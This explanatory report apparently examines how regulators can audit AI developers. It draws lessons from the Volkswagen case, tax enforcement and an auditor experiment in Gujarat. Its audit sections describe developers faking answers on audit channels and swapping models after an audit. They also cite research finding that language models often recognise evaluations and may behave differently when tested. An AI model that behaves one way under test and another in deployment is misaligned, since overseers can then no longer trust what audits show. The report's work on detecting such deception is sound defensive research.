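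The third case involves Meta's Ad Library, a searchable public archive of ads on its platforms. In December 2025 Reuters reported, from internal documents, that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly run the same searches, and deleted the scams it found. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, say this let Meta avoid both a crackdown and the cost of checking every advertiser. Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because ads deleted from the library also disappear from its platforms. That answers the charge that Meta hid ads it was still running. But the regulators were using the searches to judge how common scams were, and the cleaned-up results no longer represented the rest of Meta's ads.

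### Why one channel isn't enough

Regulators often examine a company's system through an audit channel, a connection the company sets up and runs for them. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can fail no matter how many questions the auditor asks.

Suppose a bank's model approves 40% of men's loan applications but only 10% of women's, and the auditor requires the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's. The bank can pass by changing 22 of every 90 women's rejections to approvals in the answers it gives the auditor, which raises the women's rate to 32%, while leaving its real decisions alone. If the auditor asks ten times as many questions, the bank can still pass by changing the same share of answers.

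The company sees the questions and knows how the auditor will score the answers. It sends its real answers if they would pass, and otherwise looks for a set that would and sends that instead. Unless every possible set of answers fails, the auditor can't tell whether the answers it received are real, so it can certify only the audit channel.

The auditor therefore needs a second source that shows what users get and that the company can't tailor to the auditor. The public version of the service is often the best source, provided the auditor uses accounts the company can't recognize as the auditor's. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want audit rules to guarantee access to the public version as well as to special audit channels.

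The two sources don't need to match perfectly. For example, the audit channel of a hiring tool may have a field for gender, while the public form accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names, using a method that was right 94.2% of the time in the study. Wrong guesses produce some mismatches even if the company is honest, so the auditor checks whether there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain.

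The researchers tested this on a simulated company whose model predicted people's incomes. The company made its model look fair by changing 32% of the negative results for women. An auditor who cross-checked 127 of 750 queries caught the manipulation 70% of the time. This shows that the method can work, but the model was simple and gave yes-or-no answers, so the 70% rate may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

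### How many matched queries to send

Suppose a developer gives different answers in the audit channel to 5% of questions. The auditor sends the same randomly chosen questions through both channels. If the answers never vary by chance, the probability that 59 questions reveal at least one difference is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

One difference is then enough to show that the channels aren't the same. Fewer altered answers take more questions to find.

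The randomness in a chatbot's answers makes this harder. The auditor has to compare something more stable than exact wording, such as whether the chatbot refused or whether it answered yes or no. Even then, some answers will differ by chance. If q is the rate of chance differences and γ is the share of answers the developer altered, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' formula gives the total rate of differences as

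γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q

The first part covers altered answers, which differ unless chance changes them back. The second covers unaltered answers that differ by chance. With γ at 5% and q at 2%, the total is 6.8%.

A single difference no longer means much. An honest developer with 2% chance variation would show at least one in 59 questions about 70% of the time. The auditor could act only on four or more differences, which would keep false accusations to about 3%, but this would catch the dishonest developer only 58% of the time. To get back to 95%, the auditor has to send more questions:

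| Answers that differ by chance | Matched questions needed to detect a 5% alteration |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 |
| 2% | about 190 |
| 10% | about 700 |
| 20% | about 2,000 |

Apart from the first row, these figures allow a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer. With 190 questions and 2% chance variation, for example, the auditor would act only if at least eight answers differed. Even 2,000 short questions cost little to send, so an auditor faced with chance variation should usually plan a larger test rather than give up.

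The auditor must independently measure how often answers differ by chance, for example by sending each question twice through ordinary accounts. If the developer supplied this rate, it could claim 6.8% instead of 2%, and the auditor would then attribute every altered answer to chance. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the expected number of differences would grow along with the actual number.

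After confirming a difference, the auditor still has to find its cause. The developer may be testing a new version on some customers, adding instructions for users in one country, or applying a filter in only one channel. The auditor should repeat the comparison with the same settings in both channels and then ask the developer specific questions, as CARB did with Volkswagen.

### Checking against known answers

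Some systems have no public version that an auditor can test. For instance, a bank's customers see only their own loan decisions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) suggests that the auditor collect cases whose correct answers it already knows. If a company distorts its answers to look fair, more of its answers to these cases should be wrong.

The auditor has to keep those cases secret. A company that knew them could choose answers that were both fair and accurate enough to avoid suspicion. Even when the cases are secret, the company can start from its own model's answers and change as few as possible. Developers already have software that makes a model's decisions fairer with little loss of accuracy, and a dishonest company can run it only on the auditor's questions.

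The researchers tried four such tools on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. The simulated companies could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Larger audits, of up to 5,000 cases, eliminated the problem when the task was to tell whether someone in a photograph was smiling. In the other settings, some unfairness stayed hidden.

Known answers are most useful for easy questions, which honest companies' models rarely get wrong. Almost any good model can recognize a smile, so a few odd answers stand out. But if honest companies' models get 15% of employment predictions wrong, a dishonest company can hide its changes among ordinary errors. Passing such a check on a hard task is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

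### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer an audit truthfully and then replace the model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the new model must repeat every answer the old one gave the auditor, since the auditor could ask those questions again. It then works out how much the new model's fairness could differ from the old one's.

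Suppose the auditor has checked 10% of the women and 10% of the men in a population. The gap between the two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, which is a range of 2. If the model is flexible enough to learn any pattern of answers, the gap could later change by as much as

2 − (0.10 + 0.10) = 1.8

without contradicting anything the auditor saw. Only the share of each group that the auditor checked appears in the formula, so no clever choice of questions can beat random sampling.

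Experiments on three datasets supported the link between flexibility and room for manipulation. When audits covered 10% of the data, simple linear models left little such room on the two larger datasets, while the most flexible tree-based models left far more. The study covered only yes-or-no classifiers, but large language models are also very flexible, so an auditor shouldn't expect a fixed set of questions to constrain them for long. Repeating the old questions may reveal nothing, so the auditor should bring new ones on each visit. The researchers also conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

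### Hiding which answers count

In the 2026 proposal by Godinot and colleagues, the company knows that an audit is under way but not which of its answers the auditor will use. The auditor and the company agree on a large pool of questions. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers with a digital fingerprint, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random sample through private information retrieval, an encryption technique that lets someone look up an entry in a database without revealing which one. Each lookup took about a tenth of a second with a one-gigabyte database.

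Suppose the auditor asks 400 questions, half about each group. A company that knows which questions count can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. If the 400 are instead a secret sample from a balanced pool of 2,000, the company could change the same proportion of the pool, or ten answers. That would bring the whole pool exactly to the limit, but the sample might be slightly worse than the pool, so the company would fail about half the time. To pass reliably, it has to change more than ten answers.

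The extra changes give the auditor more chances to catch the company. The auditor hides in the sample a few check questions whose true answers it already has from another source, then looks for mismatches. In simulations with 50 check questions, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% in the best case, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% in the worst, where one group was very small.

These results depend on how cautious the company is. The published counts match a company that removes all its unfairness from the pool under the new method but hides only half of it in an ordinary audit, which explains why detection roughly doubled. A company willing to risk failing could change fewer answers. It could also behave well only on the agreed pool. The check questions still need a trustworthy second source, so this method adds to matched queries rather than replacing them.

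Some cryptographic methods could let a company prove which model produced each answer while keeping the model secret. They need the company's cooperation and can take a lot of computing power. Secure chips could provide similar proof, but the auditor would have to trust their manufacturer. For now, an auditor with access to the developer's servers can compare the hash of the weights running there with that of the audited file, and check the deployment log for later changes.

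### Where the car comparison fails

A developer can replace a chatbot's model or change its instructions within a week, whereas a car model's design usually stays the same for a year or more. The auditor therefore has to send matched questions through both channels within minutes of each other, or may mistake an ordinary update for deception. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. An audit report should give the dates and version of the system it covers, and the auditor should repeat a small comparison after each major update.

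Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently under test because engineers wrote code to make them do so. A language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, since its training data includes published benchmarks and discussions of AI testing. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognizes a test could behave differently because of it, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it does. If a model learned to do this without anyone intending it, an auditor could search the developer's code and messages and find no defeat device.

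Matched questions can't detect this problem. If a question reads like a test, the model can recognize it in both channels and behave equally well in each. The auditor needs questions that resemble ordinary use, just as Thompson and colleagues needed to drive on real roads. For example, the auditor can take a random sample of real customer requests, remove the personal details, and compare the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour on the standard tests. The developer holds those requests, so the auditor should choose the sample from the full log instead of accepting one the developer has prepared.

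## Using the tools of tax enforcement against arranged opacity

Volkswagen broke the law when it installed software to cheat emissions tests, but carmakers that chose low-friction tyres for the test often broke no rule. Tax authorities deal with both illegal evasion and legal avoidance, and have developed different tools for each. Four of these tools could be adapted for AI developers, although the evidence that they work is uneven even in tax.

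### Avoidance and evasion

Evasion means breaking tax law by hiding or misstating facts. A builder who takes £10,000 in cash and leaves it off the tax return is evading tax. Avoidance means arranging real transactions so that less tax is due than lawmakers intended. For example, an employer might pay a worker's wages into a trust, which lends the worker the money and never asks for it back. The worker then argues that a loan isn't income. Arrangements like this, known as disguised remuneration, made up 99% of the avoidance schemes that individuals used in the UK in 2020–21, according to Taxation's *Tax lost to marketed avoidance schemes continues to decline* (2022).

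Many such schemes don't work. Tax Journal's *HMRC estimates that it has £10.2bn of tax ‘at risk’* reports that HMRC, the UK tax authority, believed most of the schemes it knew about in 2012 would fail in court. A worker whose scheme fails owes the tax but hasn't necessarily committed a crime.

The authority needs facts to catch the builder, and it may get them from customers or a bank. Facts alone won't stop the worker with the loan, who may have disclosed everything, so the authority has to learn of the scheme early and then persuade a court to reject it or lawmakers to ban it. It needs tools for both evasion and avoidance because it can lose money to people who evade tax by lying and to people who avoid it while telling the truth.

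AI regulators need both for the same reason. A developer that leaves a pirated dataset off its public summary is like the builder. A developer that divides its work among several companies to stay just under a threshold is more like the worker, and even with perfect records, a regulator might only confirm that it had divided the work.

### Third-party reporting

Under third-party reporting, someone other than the taxpayer tells the tax authority what the taxpayer earned. If an employer reports wages of £40,000 and the employee declares £30,000, a computer can detect the difference.

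The best-known evidence comes from a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen employees from both halves. Taxpayers had failed to declare only about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had reported, but roughly 40% of the income that nobody else had reported. The audits and letters led people to declare more of the income that nobody else reported but hardly changed how much they declared of the rest.

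The researchers randomized the audits and letters but not the third-party reporting, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the people who earn each kind of income. The self-employed, for example, have more self-reported income than most employees. But the gap is very large, and the true evasion rate for self-reported income may be even higher, because auditors can't find all the cash.

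Third-party reporting can also work across borders. More than 100 countries began automatically exchanging bank information in 2017 and 2018. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) matched the foreign banks' reports to Danish tax records and estimated that the exchange had closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Danes brought home about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and started declaring another 20%. A further 10% remained undeclared, but the tax authority could now see it and pursue it through audits.

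The system still has gaps. Boas and colleagues found that in close to 30% of cases where Danes had moved money to or from their own foreign accounts, the foreign bank had sent no report. Denmark can't easily audit or fine a bank in Singapore. Parrinello adds in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* that some institutions required to report are closely held, so their third-party reporting is in effect self-reporting.

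An AI developer also deals with outsiders who keep records:

| Third party | What it could report | What the report would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Each sale, with the buyer, dataset, size and terms | Licensed and other private data | The vendor may conceal where it got the data |
| Cloud provider | Chips and hours used by each customer | The amount of training computation | Some developers own their data centres |
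| Web host | Pages taken by each crawler, with dates | The list of crawled sites | A crawler can disguise itself |

The idea is furthest along for cloud providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and report risky customers to the government. The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule for foreign customers in January 2024. The case for extending the duty to data vendors and web hosts is inferred from the tax evidence.

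Suppose a cloud provider reports that a developer rented 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip managed 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25

That is about three times the level at which EU regulators presume systemic risk. The developer may have used some of the chips for experiments or to answer customers' questions, so the figure doesn't prove that it trained a model of that size. But a developer that declared a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations would have to explain how it used the other five sixths of its computing capacity.

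A cloud provider's report on a developer is less useful if the two have the same interests. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so a report from its cloud division would be self-reporting. Microsoft and Amazon are separate companies from OpenAI and Anthropic but have invested heavily in them. A regulator would therefore need the power to audit providers and fine them for false reports.

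The Danish results also suggest that once vendors, cloud providers and hosts report what they know, auditors can check those figures quickly and should concentrate on data that no outsider records, such as users' chats and text written by the developer's own models.

### Making designers disclose their schemes

Third-party records can reveal an undeclared payment, but they may not show how a complicated scheme works. Some countries therefore require the people who design and sell tax schemes to describe them to the tax authority.

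The UK introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime in 2004. Within days of offering a scheme, a promoter must tell HMRC how it works. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which each client must put on their tax return. The duty to disclose depends on warning signs called hallmarks, such as a demand for confidentiality or a fee that only a large tax saving would justify. A disclosed scheme may still be lawful. Disclosure gives the government an early chance to change the law and gives HMRC a list of returns to check.

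The EU's version, DAC6, dates from 2018 and covers cross-border arrangements. Advisers report to their national tax authority, which shares the reports with the other member states. If a lawyer can't report because of professional secrecy, the duty can pass to the client. In the US, taxpayers and certain advisers must disclose "reportable transactions", and the advisers must also keep client lists.

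The UK evidence is mixed. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in *Tax avoidance* (2012) that HMRC won 86% of its avoidance cases in court in 2011–12. It also credited DOTAS with helping HMRC reduce the opportunities for avoidance. But promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years, and the watchdog found no evidence that people were using avoidance schemes less. The magazine *Taxation* (2012) reported that HMRC had 41,000 open cases and couldn't enforce the rules against promoters determined to avoid disclosure.

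Use of the schemes later declined. ICAEW's *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary* puts the number of users in 2020–21 at about 31,000 individuals and 1,000 employers, after a steady fall from a record high in 2017–18. The decline can't be credited to DOTAS alone, because Parliament had also passed a general anti-avoidance rule in 2013 and, in 2014, allowed HMRC to demand disputed tax upfront from users of some schemes. The record high also partly reflected better detection. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* explains that the authority had begun systematically using employers' payroll reports, a form of third-party reporting, to find schemes that promoters were hiding.

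The remaining promoters are the hardest to reach. HMRC estimated that 20 to 30 of them were behind most of the schemes on sale, according to ICAEW. Since 18 March 2026, HMRC has not had to go to court before fining people who fail to disclose a scheme, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026). Ross Martin's *Criminal sanctions warranted for promoters of tax avoidance* reports that the government also concluded there was a case for making non-disclosure a crime.

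The US has had similar trouble. In December 2016 its tax authority, the IRS, added syndicated conservation easements to its list of reportable transactions. Investors in these deals buy shares in a piece of land, give up the right to build on it, and claim a tax deduction based on an inflated valuation. According to IRS figures given to Congress, the deductions rose from about $6 billion for 2016 to about $9 billion for 2018. The US Tax Court later found that the IRS had skipped a required public consultation before listing the deals, and Congress restricted the deductions in 2022. DAC6 is newer, and there is little evidence yet on whether it has reduced avoidance.

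The AI counterpart is also an inference. A law firm, consultant or data broker that sold an arrangement for staying outside an AI rule would have to describe it to the regulator. Hallmarks might include a contract that bars a developer from naming its data source, a fee that depends on keeping a model below a threshold, or the sale of the same corporate structure to several developers. The regulator would number the arrangement, and each developer using it would put that number in its public summary.

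An AI version of DOTAS, the UK's rules on disclosing tax avoidance schemes, would probably catch less than the original. Tax promoters need many clients, so they have to advertise, while a large AI developer can design an arrangement in its own legal department. DOTAS makes the users of some in-house schemes disclose them, and an AI version would need to do the same. It would also need to protect confidential legal advice, perhaps by requiring the developer to describe the arrangement without handing over its lawyers' opinions. The main benefit would be that a regulator could learn of a gap in its rules before most developers had used it.

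### Looking at substance instead of form

A tax authority that knows about a scheme may still have to accept it if it fits the wording of the law. Courts and lawmakers have responded with rules based on what a transaction achieves instead of how it is described on paper.

An early American example is the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory's company owned valuable shares, and she wanted to sell them without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a new company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days and took the shares for herself. Each step followed the wording of a law that let businesses reorganize without paying tax. The court ruled against her because the new company had never done any business and existed only to carry out the transfer.

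Congress wrote this idea, the economic substance doctrine, into statute in 2010. When the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. The penalty for failing is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. Many other countries have general anti-avoidance rules. The UK's applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

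The usual objection is that people need to know what the law requires before they act. A developer can check whether a number is below a threshold, but it can't be sure how an official will judge its purposes. The UK tries to limit this uncertainty with its narrow test and a panel of outsiders who give an opinion before HMRC applies the rule. Case-by-case enforcement is also slow, as HMRC's backlog in 2012 suggests.

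Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1.18 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. It stops at 9 × 10^24, below the threshold, and gives the weights to a sister company, which continues with another 2.8 × 10^24. The sister company has added 31% of the original computation, so it isn't a new provider under the one-third test, and on paper neither company has made a model above the threshold.

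A substance rule would add the two runs together if the split had no real purpose other than avoiding the duty. An auditor would ask who planned the second run, who paid for it, whether the same engineers worked on both and who sells the finished model. Messages from before the first run would be especially useful, since a plan to continue elsewhere would show that the two runs were one project. If an unrelated company had downloaded the first model a year later and trained it further for its own customers, there would be no reason to combine the runs.

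The European Commission's guidelines already partly do this. They treat later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, so the dispute in the example would be about whether the sister company was acting on its own behalf. The EU's Digital Markets Act has a broader rule, which bars large platforms from splitting up their services to get under its size thresholds. The idea that a similar rule could be used for AI training runs is an inference from that law and from tax.

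The same test works for data. Suppose a developer pays a newly formed company to gather books from a pirate library, then lists the books in its summary as a private dataset bought from a supplier. The auditor should check whether the supplier has other customers, who chose the books, and who would pay if the authors sued. A supplier with one customer, no staff and a full refund guarantee has little substance, much like Gregory's company.

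A substance rule should still allow real changes. For example, the Olmo 3 team replaced the licence-restricted SwallowMath dataset with newly generated text, which is more than relabelling the old data.

### Estimating what the missing records would show

When a taxpayer has no books, a tax authority using presumptive assessment estimates the tax from other evidence, and the taxpayer has to prove the estimate wrong. If a takeaway with no till records bought 20,000 pizza boxes, the authority might count each box as a £10 sale and assess sales of £200,000. The owner could reply that a burst pipe had ruined 3,000 of the boxes, but would need evidence, such as the plumber's bill.

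Presumptive assessment gives people a reason to keep records. US tax law makes this incentive explicit by moving the burden of proof from the taxpayer to the IRS in some court cases, but only if the taxpayer kept the required records and cooperated. Presumptive assessment also works when the records never existed, unlike an adverse inference over lost electronic records in a US court.

A copyright case at the EU's highest court shows why an author might want something similar. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that the questions about training were inadmissible because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He accepted, however, that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer questions, which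 is easier for outsiders to see than training.

France is considering a presumption of this kind. Under Senator Laure Darcos's bill, a civil court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication made this plausible, unless the provider proved otherwise. In Music Business Worldwide's translation, the indication may relate to the system's development, its deployment or "the result generated by it". Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) notes that the bill changes the rules of evidence without creating a new intellectual property right. An author would therefore still have to deal with any exception that made the use lawful.

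The bill is not yet law. France's Council of State gave it a generally favourable opinion in March 2026 (Szczepanski, 2026, *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*), and the Senate passed it unanimously in April. A committee of the National Assembly adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The next day, the full Assembly ran out of time to consider the bill (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*).

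Journal du Net's opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) argues that the bill would require providers to prove a negative, which would lead to more lawsuits and burden French AI companies. The International Center for Law & Economics' *C’est Presumé* objects to how little a claimant would need to show.

A developer's ability to prove that it didn't train on a disputed book depends on its records. If it kept a complete copy of its training data, it could let an independent expert search for the book, and could often answer within a day. Requiring this proof is harsh on a small laboratory that can't provide it because it lost its records years ago or trained in good faith on someone else's dataset. Even complete records might not settle every case, since a text search can miss disguised copies.

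A weak indication could also produce many wrong results. Suppose a court presumed that a developer had trained on any page its crawler visited. At most one in eighty of the web documents gathered for Olmo 3 reached the final mix, so if other developers are as selective, the presumption would usually be wrong about the page. The error rate would be lower for texts than for pages, because some of the discarded pages were duplicates whose text survived elsewhere. A long passage that the model reproduces word for word would be a much better trigger for the presumption.

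The French bill concerns particular works. A rule extrapolated from how tax authorities estimate income could go further and cover undocumented parts of the training data. If a developer had a duty to record its sources and couldn't account for part of a training run, the regulator could estimate what that part contained from the best available evidence. The developer could rebut the estimate with files, invoices or an independent search. The rule would presume only that the developer used the material, not that the use was unlawful, and it would exempt data gathered before the duty began.

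The dollar figure depends heavily on how much of the missing data the regulator assumes was pirated. Suppose a developer can't account for 400 billion tokens. If the regulator assumes that 16% of them came from pirated books and that a book averages 130,000 tokens, it would estimate about 490,000 pirated books. At the Anthropic settlement's rate of $3,100 a book, that comes to about $1.5 billion. If the regulator assumes 2% instead, the figures are about 62,000 books and $190 million.

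A high estimate could make an honest developer pay for books it never used, but a guilty developer could benefit from having no records if the estimate is too low. If the developer had really used 490,000 books, the 2% estimate would save it about $1.3 billion. A regulator should therefore base its estimate on evidence about the particular developer where it can, such as a vendor's invoices, internal messages or passages extracted from the model, and publish its reasons. It could also use a lower figure for developers that lost their records in a documented accident.

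### When firms change the line nobody checks

Even accurate third-party reports may not raise much tax if a firm can change another part of its return. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that Ecuador's tax authority sent in 2011 and 2012 to firms that had declared less revenue than customers, banks and others reported paying them. The authority asked each firm to correct its return.

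Only 10–20% did so. Those that replied raised their reported revenue substantially, but also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar. Since the tax was on profit, the authority collected little more than before. A sample notice lists a firm's revenue as $255,300 when the firm had declared $190,500. If that firm reported the additional $64,800 and added costs at the average rate, its taxable profit would rise by only about $2,600.

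Some of the new costs may have been real. The researchers point out that firms sometimes understate both revenue and costs to look small. But they think honest mistakes are an unlikely explanation, partly because the most common addition was to "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check. Ecuador's authority also had limited power to prosecute firms that ignored it, so a stronger regulator may get a higher response rate.

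Extending the Ecuador study to AI suggests that a rule covering one record will move the problem to another. If the AI Office checked only the list of crawled websites, a developer could have a contractor do the crawling, then report the results as a private dataset, which the EU template lets it describe in general terms. The developer's crawling record would look better, but authors would know no more than before.

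An AI auditor can check a developer's total token count more easily than Ecuador's tax authority could check a firm's profit. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens would need about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The auditor can compare that figure with the cloud provider's records. If the token total is fixed, a developer that admits to another 500 billion crawled tokens must subtract 500 billion from something else or explain the discrepancy. Repeated documents and unusual model designs complicate the calculation, but the developer can't simply add an offsetting entry as the Ecuadorian firms did.

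The notices also suggest how auditors should ask questions. When the authority gave firms the revenue figure it had calculated, those that corrected their returns closed 93% of the gap between their reported revenue and that figure on average, and 36% of them matched it exactly. When it mentioned a discrepancy without giving the amount, firms closed only 36% of the gap. Carrillo and colleagues take this as evidence that many firms were still misreporting after supposedly correcting their returns. An auditor who holds a vendor's invoice should therefore ask the developer for its own total before revealing the invoice. If that total falls far short, the auditor has reason to doubt the developer's other answers too.

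### When the money or the training moves abroad

Firms and people can also hide things by moving them to another country. In 2009 the G20 group of large economies declared the era of bank secrecy over and threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties for sharing bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) used confidential data on bank deposits to study the effect of treaties between tax havens and other countries. After a haven signed a treaty with a country, that country's residents held about 11% less in the haven's banks. But they mostly moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their home country instead of bringing it back. Two years after the crackdown began, total deposits in tax havens hadn't fallen. The data didn't separate tax evaders' money from companies'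 lawful deposits, so the paper couldn't measure exactly how much hidden wealth moved.

The treaties had two weaknesses that matter for AI rules. The 12-treaty target left most pairs of countries without an agreement, and havens met it partly by signing with one another. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens. The treaties also required a government to name a suspect before it could get information. The US made only 894 requests under its treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

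The later system of automatic exchange, which closed most of Denmark's gap, covered all the large financial centres and didn't require prior suspicion. Because these two changes came together, comparing the later system with the earlier one doesn't cleanly separate their effects. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) warns that loopholes, poor data and weak enforcement may limit the gains in other countries.

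The 2009 treaties suggest that a strict rule in one country will cause some AI developers to move the regulated activity instead of changing it. *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that French technology companies have already warned that some models, which they didn't name, could be withdrawn from France if the Darcos bill passes. These companies have an interest in making the threat sound serious. Withdrawing a product means giving up its customers, which costs far more than moving a bank deposit.

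Moving the training is more likely, because a developer can train a model abroad and still sell it in France. Copyright applies country by country, as Getty found in its English case against Stability AI. The French presumption would help an author prove that a developer used a book, but not where the developer copied it. A developer with its data centres outside France could accept that it used the book and argue that French law didn't cover the copying. Duties that depend on where a model is sold, such as the EU's public summary, are harder to escape this way.

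The AI Office's formal requests for information are closer to the old treaties than to automatic exchange, since officials must first decide whom to ask and what to ask for. A closer match would be an agreement under which cloud providers in many countries reported large training runs to the authorities wherever the model was sold. This proposal is an inference from the tax evidence, and the agreement would need wide membership to work. Until then, an auditor can look for a shift by comparing where a corporate group trained its models and bought its data before and after a new rule took effect. If the work moved to a new subsidiary abroad but the same people kept directing it from home, the auditor should also ask for the subsidiary's records.

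## Choosing and paying auditors, and protecting insiders who report

Unlike a tax inspector, who works for the government, an AI auditor usually works for the developer under audit. The developer picks the auditor, negotiates the terms and pays, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how badly this arrangement can distort audits and how much a different one can help.

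### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator certified auditors and could decertify them, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants hired and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

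The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a random half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

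Under the old rules, repeat measurements found that 44% of readings were over the legal limit, but auditors reported that fewer than 16% were. They falsely passed 29% of all readings. Many of the false figures sat just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

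Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mainly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up. The size of the fall depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

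The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor who earns more can keep the extra money without auditing more accurately. Even with repeat measurements, an auditor who needs the plant's business still gains from a reputation for leniency. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the auditors might have colluded with the people checking them.

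### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants against a legal limit. An auditor judging whether a developer has listed all its datasets has no comparable measurement to rely on, and a second auditor could honestly disagree. Repeat checks are therefore most useful for findings that anyone with the same access can reproduce, such as a token count, a file's hash or whether a licence covers a particular dataset.

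Auditors of AI developers also do far fewer audits than plant auditors. If an audit firm slants its findings at ten plants and an overseer rechecks each plant with a probability of 20%, the chance that the overseer rechecks at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. For a firm that audits only two AI developers, the chance is 36%. An overseer of AI audits should therefore recheck part of every audit instead of fully rechecking one in five.

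Random assignment is harder too, because few organisations can audit a leading developer and some of their experts own shares in one. A new auditor may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields, which would still give the developer no say in the choice.

### Independent verification organisations

Several US proposals would give much of AI oversight to private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government would license IVOs and set the outcomes it wants, and the IVOs would decide how to test for those outcomes and certify developers that pass. Fathom, a non-profit, has drafted model legislation. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main proposals.

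| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Shield developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Let the consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help developers in court without fully shielding them | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Virginia's study | Have a state commission study IVOs | Ordered |
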